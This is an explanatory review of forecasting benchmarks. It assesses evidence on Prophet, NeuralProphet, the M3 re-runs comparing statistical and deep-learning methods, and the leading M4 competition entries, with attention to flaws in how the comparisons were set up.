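Prophet fits one set of seasonal coefficients to the whole history. Suppose the level and trend of a series are known, and its yearly peak is 10 above the trend for five years and then 20 above it for the next five. One seasonal curve fitted to all ten years puts the peak at about 15. A Holt-Winters seasonal term that starts at 10 and updates once a year with $\gamma = 0.3$ reaches 18.3 after the five years of higher peaks. If next year's peak is again 20, the fixed curve will be 5 too low and the Holt-Winters term 1.7 too low.

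The fixed curve does better when the pattern is stable, because it averages out more noise. If each year's peak varies randomly around a constant value with a standard deviation of 5, the ten-year average has a typical error of 1.6, compared with 2.1 in the long run for a term updated with $\gamma = 0.3$.

An analyst who notices the change can fix the first case. Fitting only the last five years gives a peak of 20. If the swing doubled because the level did, multiplicative seasonality will capture it, and Prophet can also fit separate seasonal curves before and after a given date. But in a benchmark of thousands of series, nobody looks for such changes.

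Prophet also lacks an autoregressive term, so its recent errors do not correct its next forecast. Suppose the curve gives 100 for both today and tomorrow, but today's value is 120, and 80% of such a deviation normally carries over to the next day. Prophet still forecasts close to 100 for tomorrow, even after refitting, because one new observation among hundreds barely moves the curve. A model with an autoregressive term for the deviations forecasts 116. Ten days ahead, its correction shrinks to about 2. The missing term therefore matters most at short horizons and much less for the forecasts of a month to a year ahead that Facebook typically wanted.

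### Taylor and Letham's own test

*Forecasting at Scale* compares Prophet with other methods on one series, the number of events people created on Facebook each day. The other methods were automatic ARIMA, automatic ETS, a seasonal naive rule with a weekly cycle, and TBATS with weekly and yearly cycles. Taylor and Letham used rolling-origin evaluation to compare mean absolute percentage errors at horizons from days to months. Prophet, with its default settings, had the lowest error across these horizons.

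One series from the company that built Prophet is weak evidence, and most of the rival methods did not model that series' yearly cycle. Event creation dips at the end of each year, but according to the paper, the ARIMA forecasts captured no seasonality, and ETS and the seasonal naive rule captured only the weekly pattern. ARIMA can model both cycles if the analyst supplies sine and cosine waves as covariates. TBATS was the only rival with both cycles, so Prophet's lead over it is the most informative part of the result. The other comparisons mainly show that modeling a yearly cycle helps when a series has one.

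### Tests against ETS and ARIMA

The forecaster Peter Cotton collected many of the later tests in Data Science Central's *Is Facebook’s “Prophet” the Time-Series Messiah, or Just a Very Naughty Boy?*. Cotton complained that the original paper contained no comparisons, overlooking the one on the Facebook events series, but the results collected from other people gave little support to Prophet's reputation. Nikolaos Kourentzes ran Prophet on the M3 competition data and found its scaled errors 16% to 44% larger than those of exponential smoothing. In a study of sales forecasts by Jung and colleagues, Prophet came last on every measure, including one for quantile forecasts. They attributed this to seasonal patterns that were neither smooth nor consistent, and to Prophet not using recent observations directly.

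The results favouring Prophet in Cotton's survey mostly covered one or two series. In one, Prophet beat Holt-Winters on Kuwait's electricity load, which is almost perfectly seasonal. Another case shows that the set-up can decide which model wins. Hideaki Hayashi found that Prophet produced a plausible yearly pattern where automatic ARIMA did not, but once Hayashi specified the yearly cycle in ARIMA, it was clearly more accurate than Prophet.

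Prophet's defaults are poorly suited to the M3 series, which are mostly yearly, quarterly or monthly. According to Data Science Central, Facebook recommended Prophet for hourly, daily or weekly data with several strong seasonal patterns. On monthly data, the default yearly curve has 20 coefficients for twelve months, and holidays on particular days are of little use. Kourentzes's result is good evidence against using Prophet on such data, but weaker evidence about the daily business series for which Taylor and Letham designed it.

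*Forecasting Benchmarks and Practice*, a blog post by a data scientist at a company with sales figures from many shopping malls, describes a larger business test, also on monthly data. It compares Prophet with ETS, ARIMA and complex exponential smoothing (CES), a relative of ETS, on about 3,000 store series. The other three methods all had a lower average error than Prophet. Prophet was the most accurate of the four on 10–12% of the series by absolute error and on 20% by a measure of bias in the average. Four equally good methods would each win 25%. Prophet did quite well on the series where it won. Tuning it took almost two days on the writer's computer, while the statistical models took 20 to 30 minutes.

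Nixtla, the company behind the statistical software used in the mall test, ran its own comparison of Prophet and AutoARIMA. It used the M3 and M4 data, a collection of tourism series, and the Peyton Manning series that Facebook had used to demonstrate Prophet. Nixtla chose ARIMA's parameters with Akaike's information criterion and tuned Prophet beyond its defaults by time-series cross-validation, which compares settings by rolling-origin evaluation. *Forecasting Benchmarks and Practice* summarises the results: the statistical methods ran much faster and were often more accurate, although Prophet did better in some cases.

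Nixtla has a commercial interest in these results. It published the comparison to promote an adapter that replaces Prophet with its own AutoARIMA in existing programs, and it sells TimeGPT, a time-series foundation model. Nixtla later reported that TimeGPT-2.1 consistently outperformed "a tuned AutoML pipeline" on electricity, weather and retail data. The pipeline, from the software company Databricks, searched over AutoARIMA and Prophet configurations and selected Prophet. Readers who see only the label might think TimeGPT-2.1 beat a broad range of tuned models. Nixtla had earlier reported that Prophet was the weaker of the two candidates, although the pipeline's choice suggests that the order can reverse on other data.

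### Cotton's critique and Taylor's response

Cotton also ran Prophet on hundreds of live data streams, including hospital waiting times, traffic speeds and market prices. The main complaint in the Data Science Central article is that Prophet's three components allow too few shapes, so the model extends straight lines and waves with unjustified confidence. For example, it forecast 181 after values had fallen from 69 to 35, and it forecast negative waiting times at Newark Airport. Its errors often kept the same sign for long stretches, a pattern that a model with an autoregressive term would have captured.

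Cotton then tried a crude correction. It sets upper and lower limits from the range and spread of the last five observations, and replaces any Prophet forecast outside them with the average of the last three observations. With 500 observations for training and a horizon of 50 steps, this reduced the root mean squared error by 25% on the forecasts it changed. Cotton also found that exponential moving averages with fixed, untuned parameters beat Prophet at every horizon tested, from 1 to 34 steps. A method that does worse than such simple methods on a set of series is a poor baseline for those series.

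The tests are weaker evidence of how Prophet performs on its intended data. Facebook's analysts usually had at least several months of daily data. Cotton's hospital series had a value every 15 minutes, and the first experiment gave Prophet 200 of them, or about two days. That is too short to learn a weekly pattern, and even the daily pattern was faint. Prophet was less accurate than repeating the last value one step ahead, but it began to do better than that rule at longer horizons. The moving-average comparison used 400 observations per series, which would be about four days at the same interval.

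By default, Prophet places no trend changepoints in the last 20% of the data, but those observations still affect the final slope. Cotton is wrong to write that Prophet does not use them to estimate the trend.

*Forecasting Benchmarks and Practice* reports that, in a tweet, Taylor largely agreed with Cotton's criticisms. It also cites Hyndman's textbook, which states that Prophet is rarely more accurate than the alternatives.

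### NeuralProphet

*NeuralProphet* (Triebe, Hewamalage and colleagues, 2021) rebuilds Prophet with neural-network software, which makes it possible to see which part missing from Prophet reduces its accuracy the most. It keeps the trend with changepoints, the Fourier seasonality and the holiday terms, and adds an optional module that takes the latest observations, or lags, as inputs. This module is a classic linear autoregression unless it is given hidden layers, which make it a neural network that can learn non-linear relationships.

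Prophet and NeuralProphet were tested without tuning on 16 series, ranging from 144 months of airline passengers to almost half a million minutes of wind power. Forecasts were scored by MASE, scaled by the error of the plain naive rule. Prophet averaged 8.54 and NeuralProphet without lags averaged 8.49, so the new software and training method alone made almost no difference. Adding one linear lag reduced NeuralProphet's average to 0.83. The table shows the average MASE of versions with more lags, with and without hidden layers.

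| NeuralProphet version | 1 step | 3 steps | 15 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 lags, linear | 0.62 | 0.99 | 2.07 | not tested |
| 30 lags, two hidden layers | 0.59 | 0.91 | 1.89 | not tested |
| 120 lags, linear | 0.62 | 0.94 | 1.97 | 3.77 |
| 120 lags, four hidden layers | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.86 | 3.03 |

The best version with hidden layers had a one-step error of 0.59, 7.95 below Prophet's. Thirty linear lags account for 7.87 of that difference, or 99%, and hidden layers for 0.03. With 120 lags, hidden layers made the one-step forecasts slightly worse. Hidden layers helped more at long horizons. At 60 steps, four hidden layers reduced the error by about 20%, though the one-standard-deviation ranges with and without them overlap.

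The figure for Prophet is not comparable with the others, however. Each test period was 10% of a series, and Prophet forecast all of it at once. The versions with lags received every new observation during the test and never forecast more than 60 steps ahead. For the hourly electricity load in Texas, one test period is about 15,500 hours, so Prophet was forecasting up to 21 months ahead while the version with one lag was forecasting the next hour. Triebe and colleagues describe this procedure openly, but they claim in their abstract an improvement of 55% to 92% for short to medium-term forecasts. That range corresponds to comparing Prophet's 8.54 with 3.77 at 60 steps and 0.62 at one step. It therefore includes the benefits of both autoregression and a much shorter horizon, and the two effects cannot be separated using the table.

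A fairer test would refit Prophet at each forecast origin and score it at the same horizons. Prophet would probably still lose at one step on most of these series, for the reason shown in the example with 100 and 116. But a win for the linear version would not show that neural networks beat classical methods, because linear autoregression is itself a classical method. The comparison needed ARIMA with the same seasonal waves as covariates, but Triebe and colleagues tested only Prophet and NeuralProphet.

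Prophet was far more competitive on human activity than on energy data. On energy data, its MASE was 11.13, against 3.78 at 60 steps for the linear version with 120 lags. On three series of human activity (airline passengers, visits to a web page and births), Prophet's MASE was only 1.11, even though it forecast the whole test period at once. At 60 steps, the linear version with 120 lags scored 1.38, and the one with four hidden layers scored 1.05. The comparison is inexact because the versions with 120 lags were not tested on the airline series, which was too short. Human activity has strong seasonal patterns, and recent deviations from them fade quickly, so a fixed curve loses little accuracy. Triebe and colleagues themselves recommend Prophet over NeuralProphet for very small datasets, and consider either suitable for long-range forecasts.

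### The case for Prophet

Prophet's defenders mostly point to features that the tests above did not use. Bytepawn's *Ask HN*, a practitioner's post about forecasting business series, praises Prophet for handling holidays, covariates, growth trends and changepoints without extra work, and reports that other libraries are rarely needed. One of the critics it quotes replies that Prophet is mostly regression with a flexible trend. Both can be right, since Prophet is convenient because it has these regression terms built in.

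Prophet has a practical advantage when data are missing, because it fits a function of the date and can skip days without observations. Without filling the gaps, NeuralProphet with 10 lags and a horizon of 3 would lose 13 training examples for each missing value, so it includes a procedure to fill them. Standard Holt-Winters also needs an observed or substitute value at every step.

Holidays and covariates can greatly affect forecast accuracy. A retailer's sales around Christmas, for example, may depend more on the calendar than on last week's forecast errors. Prophet can use this information, but a benchmark that gives each model only a column of numbers withholds it, and one that uses arbitrary dates can also misplace the yearly pattern. ARIMA and some versions of ETS accept the same holiday indicators, so this advantage is not exclusive to Prophet.

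Analyst adjustment is the hardest part of the defence to assess. Taylor and Letham meant the defaults to be a starting point: the software flags forecasts that look poor, and an analyst then changes the capacity, the changepoints or the seasonality. A test of default Prophet leaves out that step, but so does a test of default ARIMA, and a benchmark on thousands of series cannot practically include it. Testing the claim that analysts do better with Prophet than with other tools would require an experiment in which analysts use both, and none of the tests above included one.

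### A stand-in for classical methods

Analytics India Magazine reported the forecaster Valery Manokhin's view that recent papers had stopped using Prophet as a baseline because it performs poorly on general forecasting tasks. But the paper that introduced Informer, a transformer for long horizons, used Prophet as a baseline, and the TempusBench leaderboard includes it. Prophet's maintainers now accept only bug fixes and similar upkeep, so future studies will test essentially the same model.

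Prophet cannot represent classical methods as a class because it does not use the latest observations to set the starting point of the forecast, as ETS, ARIMA, Theta and even the naive rule do. At a horizon of one hour or one day, a neural network may beat Prophet simply because it uses recent values, and a linear model with a single lag can do the same. Prophet is a stronger baseline on daily data with stable weekly and yearly patterns and a horizon of months, so beating it there is more meaningful.

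A study that includes Prophet because companies already use it should give it the relevant holidays and covariates, choose sensibly between additive and multiplicative seasonality, tune the trend-flexibility parameter $\tau$, and refit the model at each forecast origin. ARIMA with Fourier terms and holiday covariates is a more informative comparator for claims about neural networks on the same daily data. It has Prophet's calendar terms and the autoregression that Prophet lacks, so a network that beats it must be adding something beyond both.

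## The M3 data re-run with machine learning and deep learning

The data from the M3 competition became a standard test set for forecasting methods. It has 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics, of which 645 are yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 of other kinds. Contestants forecast the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 18 of each monthly series and the last 8 of the rest. Two later studies with three authors in common drew opposite conclusions from the data, partly because of how each study was set up. The 2018 study found that simple statistical methods beat neural networks, while the 2022 study found that a combination of 200 neural networks beat a combination of two statistical methods.

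Neural networks had a modest record on these data before 2018. The one automated network in the original contest had an average sMAPE of 14.1%, compared with 13.0% for Theta and 15.5% for Naive 2. In 2011, Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos published the results of a neural network contest that used some of the monthly series. The best network had an sMAPE of 15.18%, behind Theta at 14.89%.

### A separate network for every series

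Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, compared eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on the 1,045 monthly M3 series with more than 80 observations. They began the work after failing to get the information needed to replicate a paper with surprisingly accurate stock-market forecasts. The statistical methods were Naive 2, three kinds of exponential smoothing (simple, Holt and damped), the average of those three, Theta, automatic ARIMA and ETS. The machine-learning methods were six kinds of neural network and four others, such as regression trees.

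In the main test, each method forecast one month ahead for each of the last 18 months. The best machine-learning method was a Bayesian neural network, with an sMAPE of 8.17%. The only statistical method it beat was Naive 2, which scored 8.58%. The other seven statistical methods scored between 7.12% and 7.32%. Eight of the ten machine-learning methods were less accurate than Naive 2.

The networks had very little data to learn from, because Makridakis and colleagues trained a separate one on each series of 81 to 126 months. Their multi-layer perceptron, a basic network with one hidden layer, took up to five past values as inputs. With five inputs, it had eleven hidden nodes and 78 weights to estimate, but a series of 81 months provides only 76 training examples. Damped exponential smoothing estimates five numbers from the same series: three smoothing parameters, a starting level and a starting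 trend.

The LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long periods, fitted the historical data more closely than ARIMA did but forecast less accurately, with a one-step sMAPE of 11.67% against 7.19%. It probably learned noise in the short series, as the 2018 study also suggests. Smyl (2020), who won M4 with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, calls training one model on many series a requirement for using machine learning successfully. The 2018 results are therefore good evidence against fitting a separate network to about a hundred monthly values, but weak evidence about global networks, which are trained on many series.

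Both the machine-learning and the statistical methods also benefited from choices that relied on the test data. Makridakis and colleagues tried ten ways of preparing the data for the perceptron and compared their errors on the test months. They then chose the one with the lowest MASE and used it for all the machine-learning methods. Another preparation would have given the perceptron a better sMAPE, 7.96% instead of 8.39%, but that is still worse than every statistical method except Naive 2. They picked statistical methods partly because these had done well in M3, which had used the same test months.

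The two best networks also forecast all 18 months from a single origin. By sMAPE, Theta came first with 10.89%, and the Bayesian network, at 12.09%, again beat only Naive 2. By MASE, the Bayesian network also beat simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method. The networks were most accurate when they forecast one month ahead and used each forecast as an input for the next. A perceptron with 18 outputs, one per month, had an sMAPE of 13.49%, compared with 12.29% for the step-by-step version. The 18-output version is at a disadvantage because it has to learn 18 tasks from one short series.

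### Four deep models trained on many series

Critics on Twitter and in commentaries on M4 objected that forecasting studies had not used the full power of deep learning. The three authors replied that no mature deep-learning package for forecasting was publicly available when they ran their tests in early 2017. With three new co-authors, they then published *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022), which kept the 1,045 series and the 18-month horizon but added four deep global models.

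DeepAR is a recurrent network that forecasts one step at a time. WaveNet, first used to generate audio, also works step by step, but it finds patterns with convolutions, which are small filters that slide along the series. Feed-Forward is a multi-layer perceptron with up to three hidden layers. The Transformer uses attention to give different weights to different past values. All four come from GluonTS, a toolkit from Amazon, which also supported the study through a research award.

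The journal received *Statistical, machine learning and deep learning forecasting methods* in July 2020 and published it online in September 2022, ahead of the 2023 print issue. The paper's results therefore describe deep models from around 2020 and don't show how current ones would perform.

The deep models were tuned far more thoroughly than the networks of 2018. An automated search chose their architecture, training settings, data preparation and extra inputs, validating on the last part of the training data. The search took 7,289 hours (about 304 days) of computing. For each of the four types of model, the authors then trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and took the median forecast. The median of all 200 networks is called Ensemble-DL. The main benchmark, Ensemble-S, is the average of the ARIMA and ETS forecasts.

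The table shows average errors over the 18 months and computing time without the search.

| Method | Fitted models per forecast | sMAPE (%) | MASE | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 1 | 12.71 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Bayesian network (2018) | 100 | 12.09 | 0.93 | 47 |
| ARIMA | 1 | 11.98 | 0.91 | 44 |
| ETS | 1 | 11.17 | 0.90 | 34 |
| Ensemble-S | 2 | 10.97 | 0.88 | 78 |
| DeepAR | 50 | 11.25 | 0.93 | 9,064 |
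| Transformer | 50 | 11.36 | 0.96 | 1,374 |
| Feed-Forward | 50 | 11.51 | 0.91 | 1,370 |
| WaveNet | 50 | 11.51 | 0.97 | 8,872 |
| Ensemble-DL | 200 | 10.41 | 0.86 | 20,680 |

Ensemble-DL's error is 5.1% lower than Ensemble-S's by sMAPE and 2.3% lower by MASE. But ETS, with one model per series, beats each of the four types of deep learning model on both measures, even though each type's forecast is the median from 50 networks. The conclusion therefore depends on which models are compared. A paper comparing ETS with DeepAR would have reported a narrow win for ETS, while one comparing ETS with Ensemble-DL would have reported a 6.8% improvement from deep learning.

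It is unclear how much of the progress since 2018 came from global training. A network trained on all 1,045 series has at least 84,000 monthly values to learn from, instead of about a hundred. In the closest comparison, sMAPE fell from 12.29% for the local perceptron to 11.51% for the global one. But the global perceptron also had more layers, settings chosen through a long search, and a different way of forecasting several months ahead. One month ahead, it did worse than the local one, with 10.35% against 7.98%.

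### How strong Ensemble-S was

Ensemble-S was chosen on the grounds that ARIMA and ETS had been the two most accurate statistical methods in 2018. That was roughly true one month ahead, but the new comparison covered 18 months. Over that horizon, Theta, damped smoothing and the average of the three smoothing methods had all achieved a lower sMAPE than either ARIMA or ETS. Theta's sMAPE of 10.89% is slightly better than Ensemble-S's 10.97% on the same series, and the deep ensemble's lead is 4.4% over Theta, compared with 5.1% over Ensemble-S. Ensemble-S has the better MASE, however (0.88 against 0.90), so it was a reasonable comparator even if the reason for choosing it was poor.

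ARIMA may have performed below its best in the 2022 test, where its 18-month sMAPE was 11.98%, compared with 11.28% in 2018. This is probably because the 2018 test first applied a Box-Cox transformation, which evens out fluctuations that grow with the level of a series, while in 2022 ARIMA apparently ran on untransformed data. The automated search for the deep models could have chosen the same transformation but never did. If ARIMA had matched its 2018 accuracy, Ensemble-S would probably have scored better than 10.97%.

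The size of the ensembles is a more obvious imbalance. To address the objection that four types of model have an advantage over two, Makridakis and colleagues also combined the deep types in pairs. Across all 3,003 series, every pair was more accurate than Ensemble-S, by between 0.4% and 6.1%. The best pair, DeepAR and Feed-Forward, was as accurate as all four types together. This is good evidence that the deep ensemble did not win merely by having four types. However, each pair still contains 100 networks and benefits from averaging over random starting weights, which has no equivalent in ARIMA and ETS.

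The paper does not include the reverse experiment of enlarging the statistical ensemble. It cites a median of four simple statistical methods that came sixth in M4, but its own benchmark combines only two. Adding Theta and damped smoothing would have taken minutes. The gain in accuracy is uncertain, because exponential smoothing methods make similar errors, so averaging them cancels less of the error.

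Both sides might also be more accurate with something better than a simple median. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared 33 combination methods on 50 datasets and found that methods that learned how to combine forecasts were significantly more accurate than simple aggregation.

### Accuracy at one month and at eighteen

Ensemble-DL was less accurate than Ensemble-S for the first three months of the forecast. One month ahead, its sMAPE was 8.55%, which is 8.1% higher than Ensemble-S's 7.91%. It overtook Ensemble-S in the fourth month, and by the eighteenth its sMAPE was 13.81%, 8.4% lower than Ensemble-S's 15.07%.

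Makridakis and colleagues attribute this pattern to the fact that ARIMA and ETS are usually fitted to forecast one step ahead. They say the deep models learn to forecast the whole horizon and lose some accuracy in the first months as a result.

A made-up case shows how the two aims can conflict. Suppose one set of parameters gives a typical error of 4 in the level and 0.5 per month in the slope, and another gives 5 in the level and 0.2 in the slope. If the errors add up, the forecasts $h$ months ahead miss by

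$$4 + 0.5h \quad\text{and}\quad 5 + 0.2h .$$

One month ahead, the first set has an error of 4.5 and the second 5.2, so one-step fitting selects the first. But the second set is more accurate from the fourth month onwards, and at 18 months its error is 8.6, compared with 13 for the first.

To test the explanation, the authors fitted Holt's method to the 1,045 series twice, choosing the smoothing parameters first by the one-step error and then by the average error of 18-step-ahead forecasts. The one-step version was more accurate in the first months, its advantage faded towards the middle of the horizon, and the 18-step version was more accurate in the last months. Both versions used the same equations, so changing the fitting criterion is enough to produce this kind of reversal.

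The experiment does not show how much of the gap between the two ensembles comes from the fitting criterion. Holt's undamped trend makes its long forecasts unusually sensitive to the parameters, so the effect on ETS and ARIMA could be smaller. The deep models' results are also only partly consistent with this explanation. DeepAR is normally trained to predict the next value, much as ARIMA is, and its error one month ahead was almost as low (8.05% against 8.02%). Feed-Forward, which predicts the whole horizon at once, had an error of 10.35%. But WaveNet also predicts one step at a time, and its error was 10.06%.

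If the explanation is even partly right, Ensemble-S was at an avoidable disadvantage. Fitting ETS and ARIMA for the longer horizon might have reduced their errors in the months where Ensemble-DL had its largest lead. The authors refitted only Holt's method and did not add a multi-step version of ETS or ARIMA to the main comparison.

As a practical compromise, they suggest using statistical methods for the near future and deep ones further out. On these data the gain would have been small. Using Ensemble-S for the first three months and Ensemble-DL for the rest would have lowered the average sMAPE from 10.41% to about 10.36%, even with the switching point chosen in hindsight.

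### All 3,003 series and stronger statistical methods

On the full M3 collection, Ensemble-DL had an sMAPE of 12.27% and Ensemble-S had 13.04%, a relative difference of 5.9%. Makridakis and colleagues also repeated the test from two successive, non-overlapping forecast origins. Ensemble-DL averaged 12.60% and Ensemble-S averaged 13.50%, so the result does not depend on one test period. An ensemble of N-BEATS, a deep model from outside GluonTS, had an sMAPE of 12.37%.

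The full collection also allows comparisons with statistical methods from the original contest and later studies. The table includes Theta from the contest and two later methods, DOTM and EXP. DOTM is an optimised version of Theta. EXP, which three of the 2022 study's own authors developed, combines data smoothing, a variant of Theta and seasonal factors shrunk to make them less extreme.

| sMAPE (%) | Ensemble-S | Theta | DOTM | EXP | Ensemble-DL |
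|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 16.49 | 16.97 | 15.94 | 16.39 | 15.29 |
| Quarterly | 9.50 | 8.96 | 9.28 | 8.98 | 8.79 |
| Monthly | 13.83 | 13.89 | 13.74 | 13.43 | 13.07 |
| Other | 4.37 | 4.41 | 4.58 | 5.46 | 4.32 |
| All | 13.04 | 13.05 | 12.90 | 12.71 | 12.27 |

Against EXP, Ensemble-DL's overall lead is 3.5% instead of 5.9%. EXP also ties with DeepAR, the best of the four deep types, which scored 12.71% as a median of 50 networks. The lead shrinks most on the quarterly series, where Ensemble-DL is 7.5% better than Ensemble-S but only 1.9% better than Theta, a method from the original contest. Comparing only with Ensemble-S would therefore overstate what deep learning added to quarterly forecasts by a factor of about four.

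EXP and DOTM may look slightly more accurate than they are. Their developers tested them on M3 long after its answers had become public, and published methods tend to be the ones that scored well. Theta doesn't have this advantage, because its developers entered it in the original contest. Theta ties with Ensemble-S overall, so Ensemble-DL's lead over the best method of 2000 is about 6%. Ensemble-DL's lead over the strongest fair statistical opponent is probably between 3.5% and 6%, leaving aside any larger statistical ensemble.

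In the significance test, which compares average ranks over all the series, Ensemble-DL is clearly ahead of every other method included. But the only statistical methods included are ARIMA, ETS, Ensemble-S and a linear regression. The test omits Theta, DOTM and EXP, so it doesn't show whether Ensemble-DL's smaller leads over them are significant.

On the full collection, the deep ensemble is no longer weaker at short horizons. The two ensembles tie at 8.35% one step ahead, and Ensemble-DL is 10.3% better at step 18. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that the networks do better at step one when they have only 6 or 8 steps to learn instead of 18. That is plausible, but the yearly and quarterly series also have stronger trends and less seasonality than the monthly ones. In a separate regression, the authors found that Ensemble-DL coped relatively well with trends and noise, while Ensemble-S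 did relatively well on seasonal series. Results at different steps are also not fully comparable, because only the monthly series have forecasts beyond step 8.

### Learning from other series

Ensemble-DL learned from the whole collection, and part of its lead may come from that extra data. Makridakis and colleagues also trained a simple global linear regression on the same collection. It predicts the next value from the last 6 values of yearly series, the last 18 of monthly series and the last 8 of the others. On yearly data, the regression had an error of 16.72%, lower than both ARIMA and ETS. On quarterly data its error was 17.52%, far above Naive 2's 9.95%, and it was also less accurate than Naive 2 on monthly data.

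The authors conclude that a single linear model is too simple for seasonal series. This explanation is hard to accept in full because the seasonal naive forecast is itself a linear model, with a weight of 1 on the value from one cycle earlier and 0 on everything else. A regression on eight quarterly values or eighteen monthly ones could have learned those weights. The linear model's error was nearly twice that of Naive 2, which suggests a problem with the set-up, such as series with large values dominating the fit, although the published results cannot confirm this. The study therefore does not show how much of the deep models' accuracy a well-prepared global linear model could have matched.

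The networks also had information that ARIMA and ETS lacked. The search could give them each series' starting date, subject area (finance or industry, for example) and identifying number, and it kept these inputs for some models, including DeepAR on monthly data. Using subject areas is legitimate, since a forecaster would know them, but the dates could add to the risk of leakage. That risk already exists because M3 series, like M4 series, cover different periods, and the dates could make it easier for a network to match a recession in one series to the test period of another. The paper presents the varied dates as a strength because no single economic episode can decide the result. That is true, but only the global models could have gained from leakage, and the paper does not measure how much it helped.

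### The price of the improvement

Training the 200 networks and forecasting the 1,045 series took 20,680 minutes, or about two weeks, compared with 78 minutes for Ensemble-S. These figures exclude the search for good settings because its length depends on the experimenter's choices. Including it would multiply the deep ensemble's total by about 22. The 78 minutes for the statistical ensemble already include automatic model selection.

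Makridakis and colleagues drew random subsets of the deep ensemble's 200 networks and found that about 75 were enough for similar accuracy, at roughly a third of the computing time. A company could also save time by spreading the training over many processors, or by training once and reusing the networks for several months. Without such savings, a retailer that retrained all 200 networks every month would spend half of each month waiting for a forecast. Its average error would be about 5% lower than with two standard statistical models, which could produce a forecast in an hour and a quarter.

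## The M4 and M5 competitions

In a forecasting competition, each team sets up its own method and submits forecasts without knowing the outcomes. Experts in exponential smoothing or neural networks can therefore tune their own methods instead of relying on a rival to do it well. The organisers still choose the data, the error measure and the benchmarks, and these choices affected what M4 and M5 could show.

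### M4's benchmarks and its pure machine-learning entries

M4 ran from January to May 2018, and entrants forecast 100,000 series, from yearly to hourly. The organisers used as benchmarks three naive rules, three kinds of exponential smoothing (simple, Holt and damped), Theta, automatic ETS and ARIMA, and two small neural networks. Their main benchmark was Comb, the average of the simple, Holt and damped forecasts.

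Pure machine-learning methods did badly. Of the six entered, none was more accurate than Comb and only one was more accurate than Naive 2, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts.

Six entries are a small sample, and the organisers' own networks were probably weaker than they could have been. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) replicated the main M4 results with a different software package. The naive results were identical and the statistical ones differed slightly, but the machine-learning models were much more accurate than in the original. Simple machine-learning models also beat the statistical ones on the hourly series.

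### Smoothing equations inside a recurrent network

The winning entry came from Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber. It was close to 10% more accurate than Comb by sMAPE. Smyl (2020) explains in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* that each series has its own smoothing parameters and starting seasonal factors, as in Holt-Winters, while many series share the weights of one network.

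The method first calculates a level and seasonal factors for each series. For monthly data, the equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t &= (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t},\\
s_{t+12} &= (1-\gamma)\,s_t + \gamma\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t},
\end{aligned}$$

where $s_t$ is the factor for month $t$, estimated from earlier years. This is multiplicative Holt-Winters without the trend.

Next, the method takes a window of recent values, divides each by the latest level and by its own seasonal factor, and takes the logarithm. If the level is 200 and December's factor is 1.2, a December value of 240 becomes $\log(240/(200 \times 1.2)) = 0$. This makes series of very different sizes and seasonal patterns similar enough to train one network on all of them.

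The network, a stack of LSTM layers, produces one number $n_h$ for each future month, and the method converts these numbers back into forecasts:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t \, s_{t+h}\, e^{n_h}.$$

With a level of 200, a factor of 1.2 and $n_h = 0.05$, the forecast is 252. The network replaces the straight-line trend of Holt-Winters and can produce a curved trend.

Finally, training adjusts the network's weights and each series' smoothing parameters together to reduce forecast error. Forecasters usually remove seasonality before training the network, so errors in the seasonal adjustment stay in the data. In Smyl's method, the seasonal adjustment improves as the network trains.

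Smyl also adapted the method to the contest. The training loss was close to absolute error, like M4's score, with a small correction because the logarithms made forecasts too high. A penalty kept the level smooth, and Smyl thinks the entry might not have won without it. For the submission, Smyl averaged forecasts from several late stages of several training runs. Comb averages only three forecasts, and forecasters normally fit its components by minimizing squared one-step errors.

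Smyl's earlier work suggests that the smoothing equations mattered. On the M3 data, Smyl's networks had beaten statistical methods on yearly series but not on monthly ones, where a separate decomposition removed the seasonality beforehand. The comparison is not controlled, because the networks also changed between the two projects. The hybrid did less well on daily and weekly series, which were a small part of M4. After the contest, Smyl found that the smoothing parameters had been changing too slowly in training. Tripling their learning rate made the hybrid about as accurate on these series as the best benchmarks.

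### Learned weights and a simple median

The runner-up, FFORMA, left the forecasting to existing methods and learned how to weight them. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, describe two phases. In the first, they hold back the end of each training series, forecast it with every method and record the errors. They also calculate features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. A model made of many small decision trees then learns which weights give the lowest average error for series with given features. In the second phase, it assigns weights to a new series from that series' features $x$:

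$$\hat y = \sum_j w_j(x)\,\hat y_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j(x) = 1.$$

If ETS forecasts 120, Theta 110 and the naive rule 100, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a combined forecast of 115. FFORMA combined seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, so almost all the forecasts it averaged were classical.

A much simpler combination came close to both. In *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, Petropoulos and Svetunkov took the median of four statistical forecasts, from ETS, complex exponential smoothing, ARIMA and an optimised Theta, and finished sixth. M4's organisers later wrote in a paper that the two best entries were "similarly accurate" to this median. If so, most of the winner's lead of nearly 10% over Comb is due to Comb being weak. Comb averages three similar smoothing methods, while the median also draws on ARIMA and Theta. The median is a better comparator for the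 hybrid than Comb, and Petropoulos and Svetunkov submitted it before the results were known.

In 2019, Oreshkin and colleagues introduced N-BEATS, a neural network with no smoothing equations or seasonal adjustment. It is a chain of blocks made of ordinary network layers. The first block receives the recent values of the series. Each block produces a forecast and an approximation of its input, and the network subtracts the approximation from the input and passes the remainder to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts. An ensemble of these networks had an error about 3% lower than Smyl's hybrid on the M4 data.

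N-BEATS had an advantage over the M4 entries because it was developed after the outcomes became public. Even so, N-BEATS is a pure neural network and it beat the M4 winner, which is strong evidence that the six machine-learning entries did not fail simply because they lacked statistical components. M4 has since become a common test set, including for foundation models.

### Walmart's sales and the exponential-smoothing benchmark

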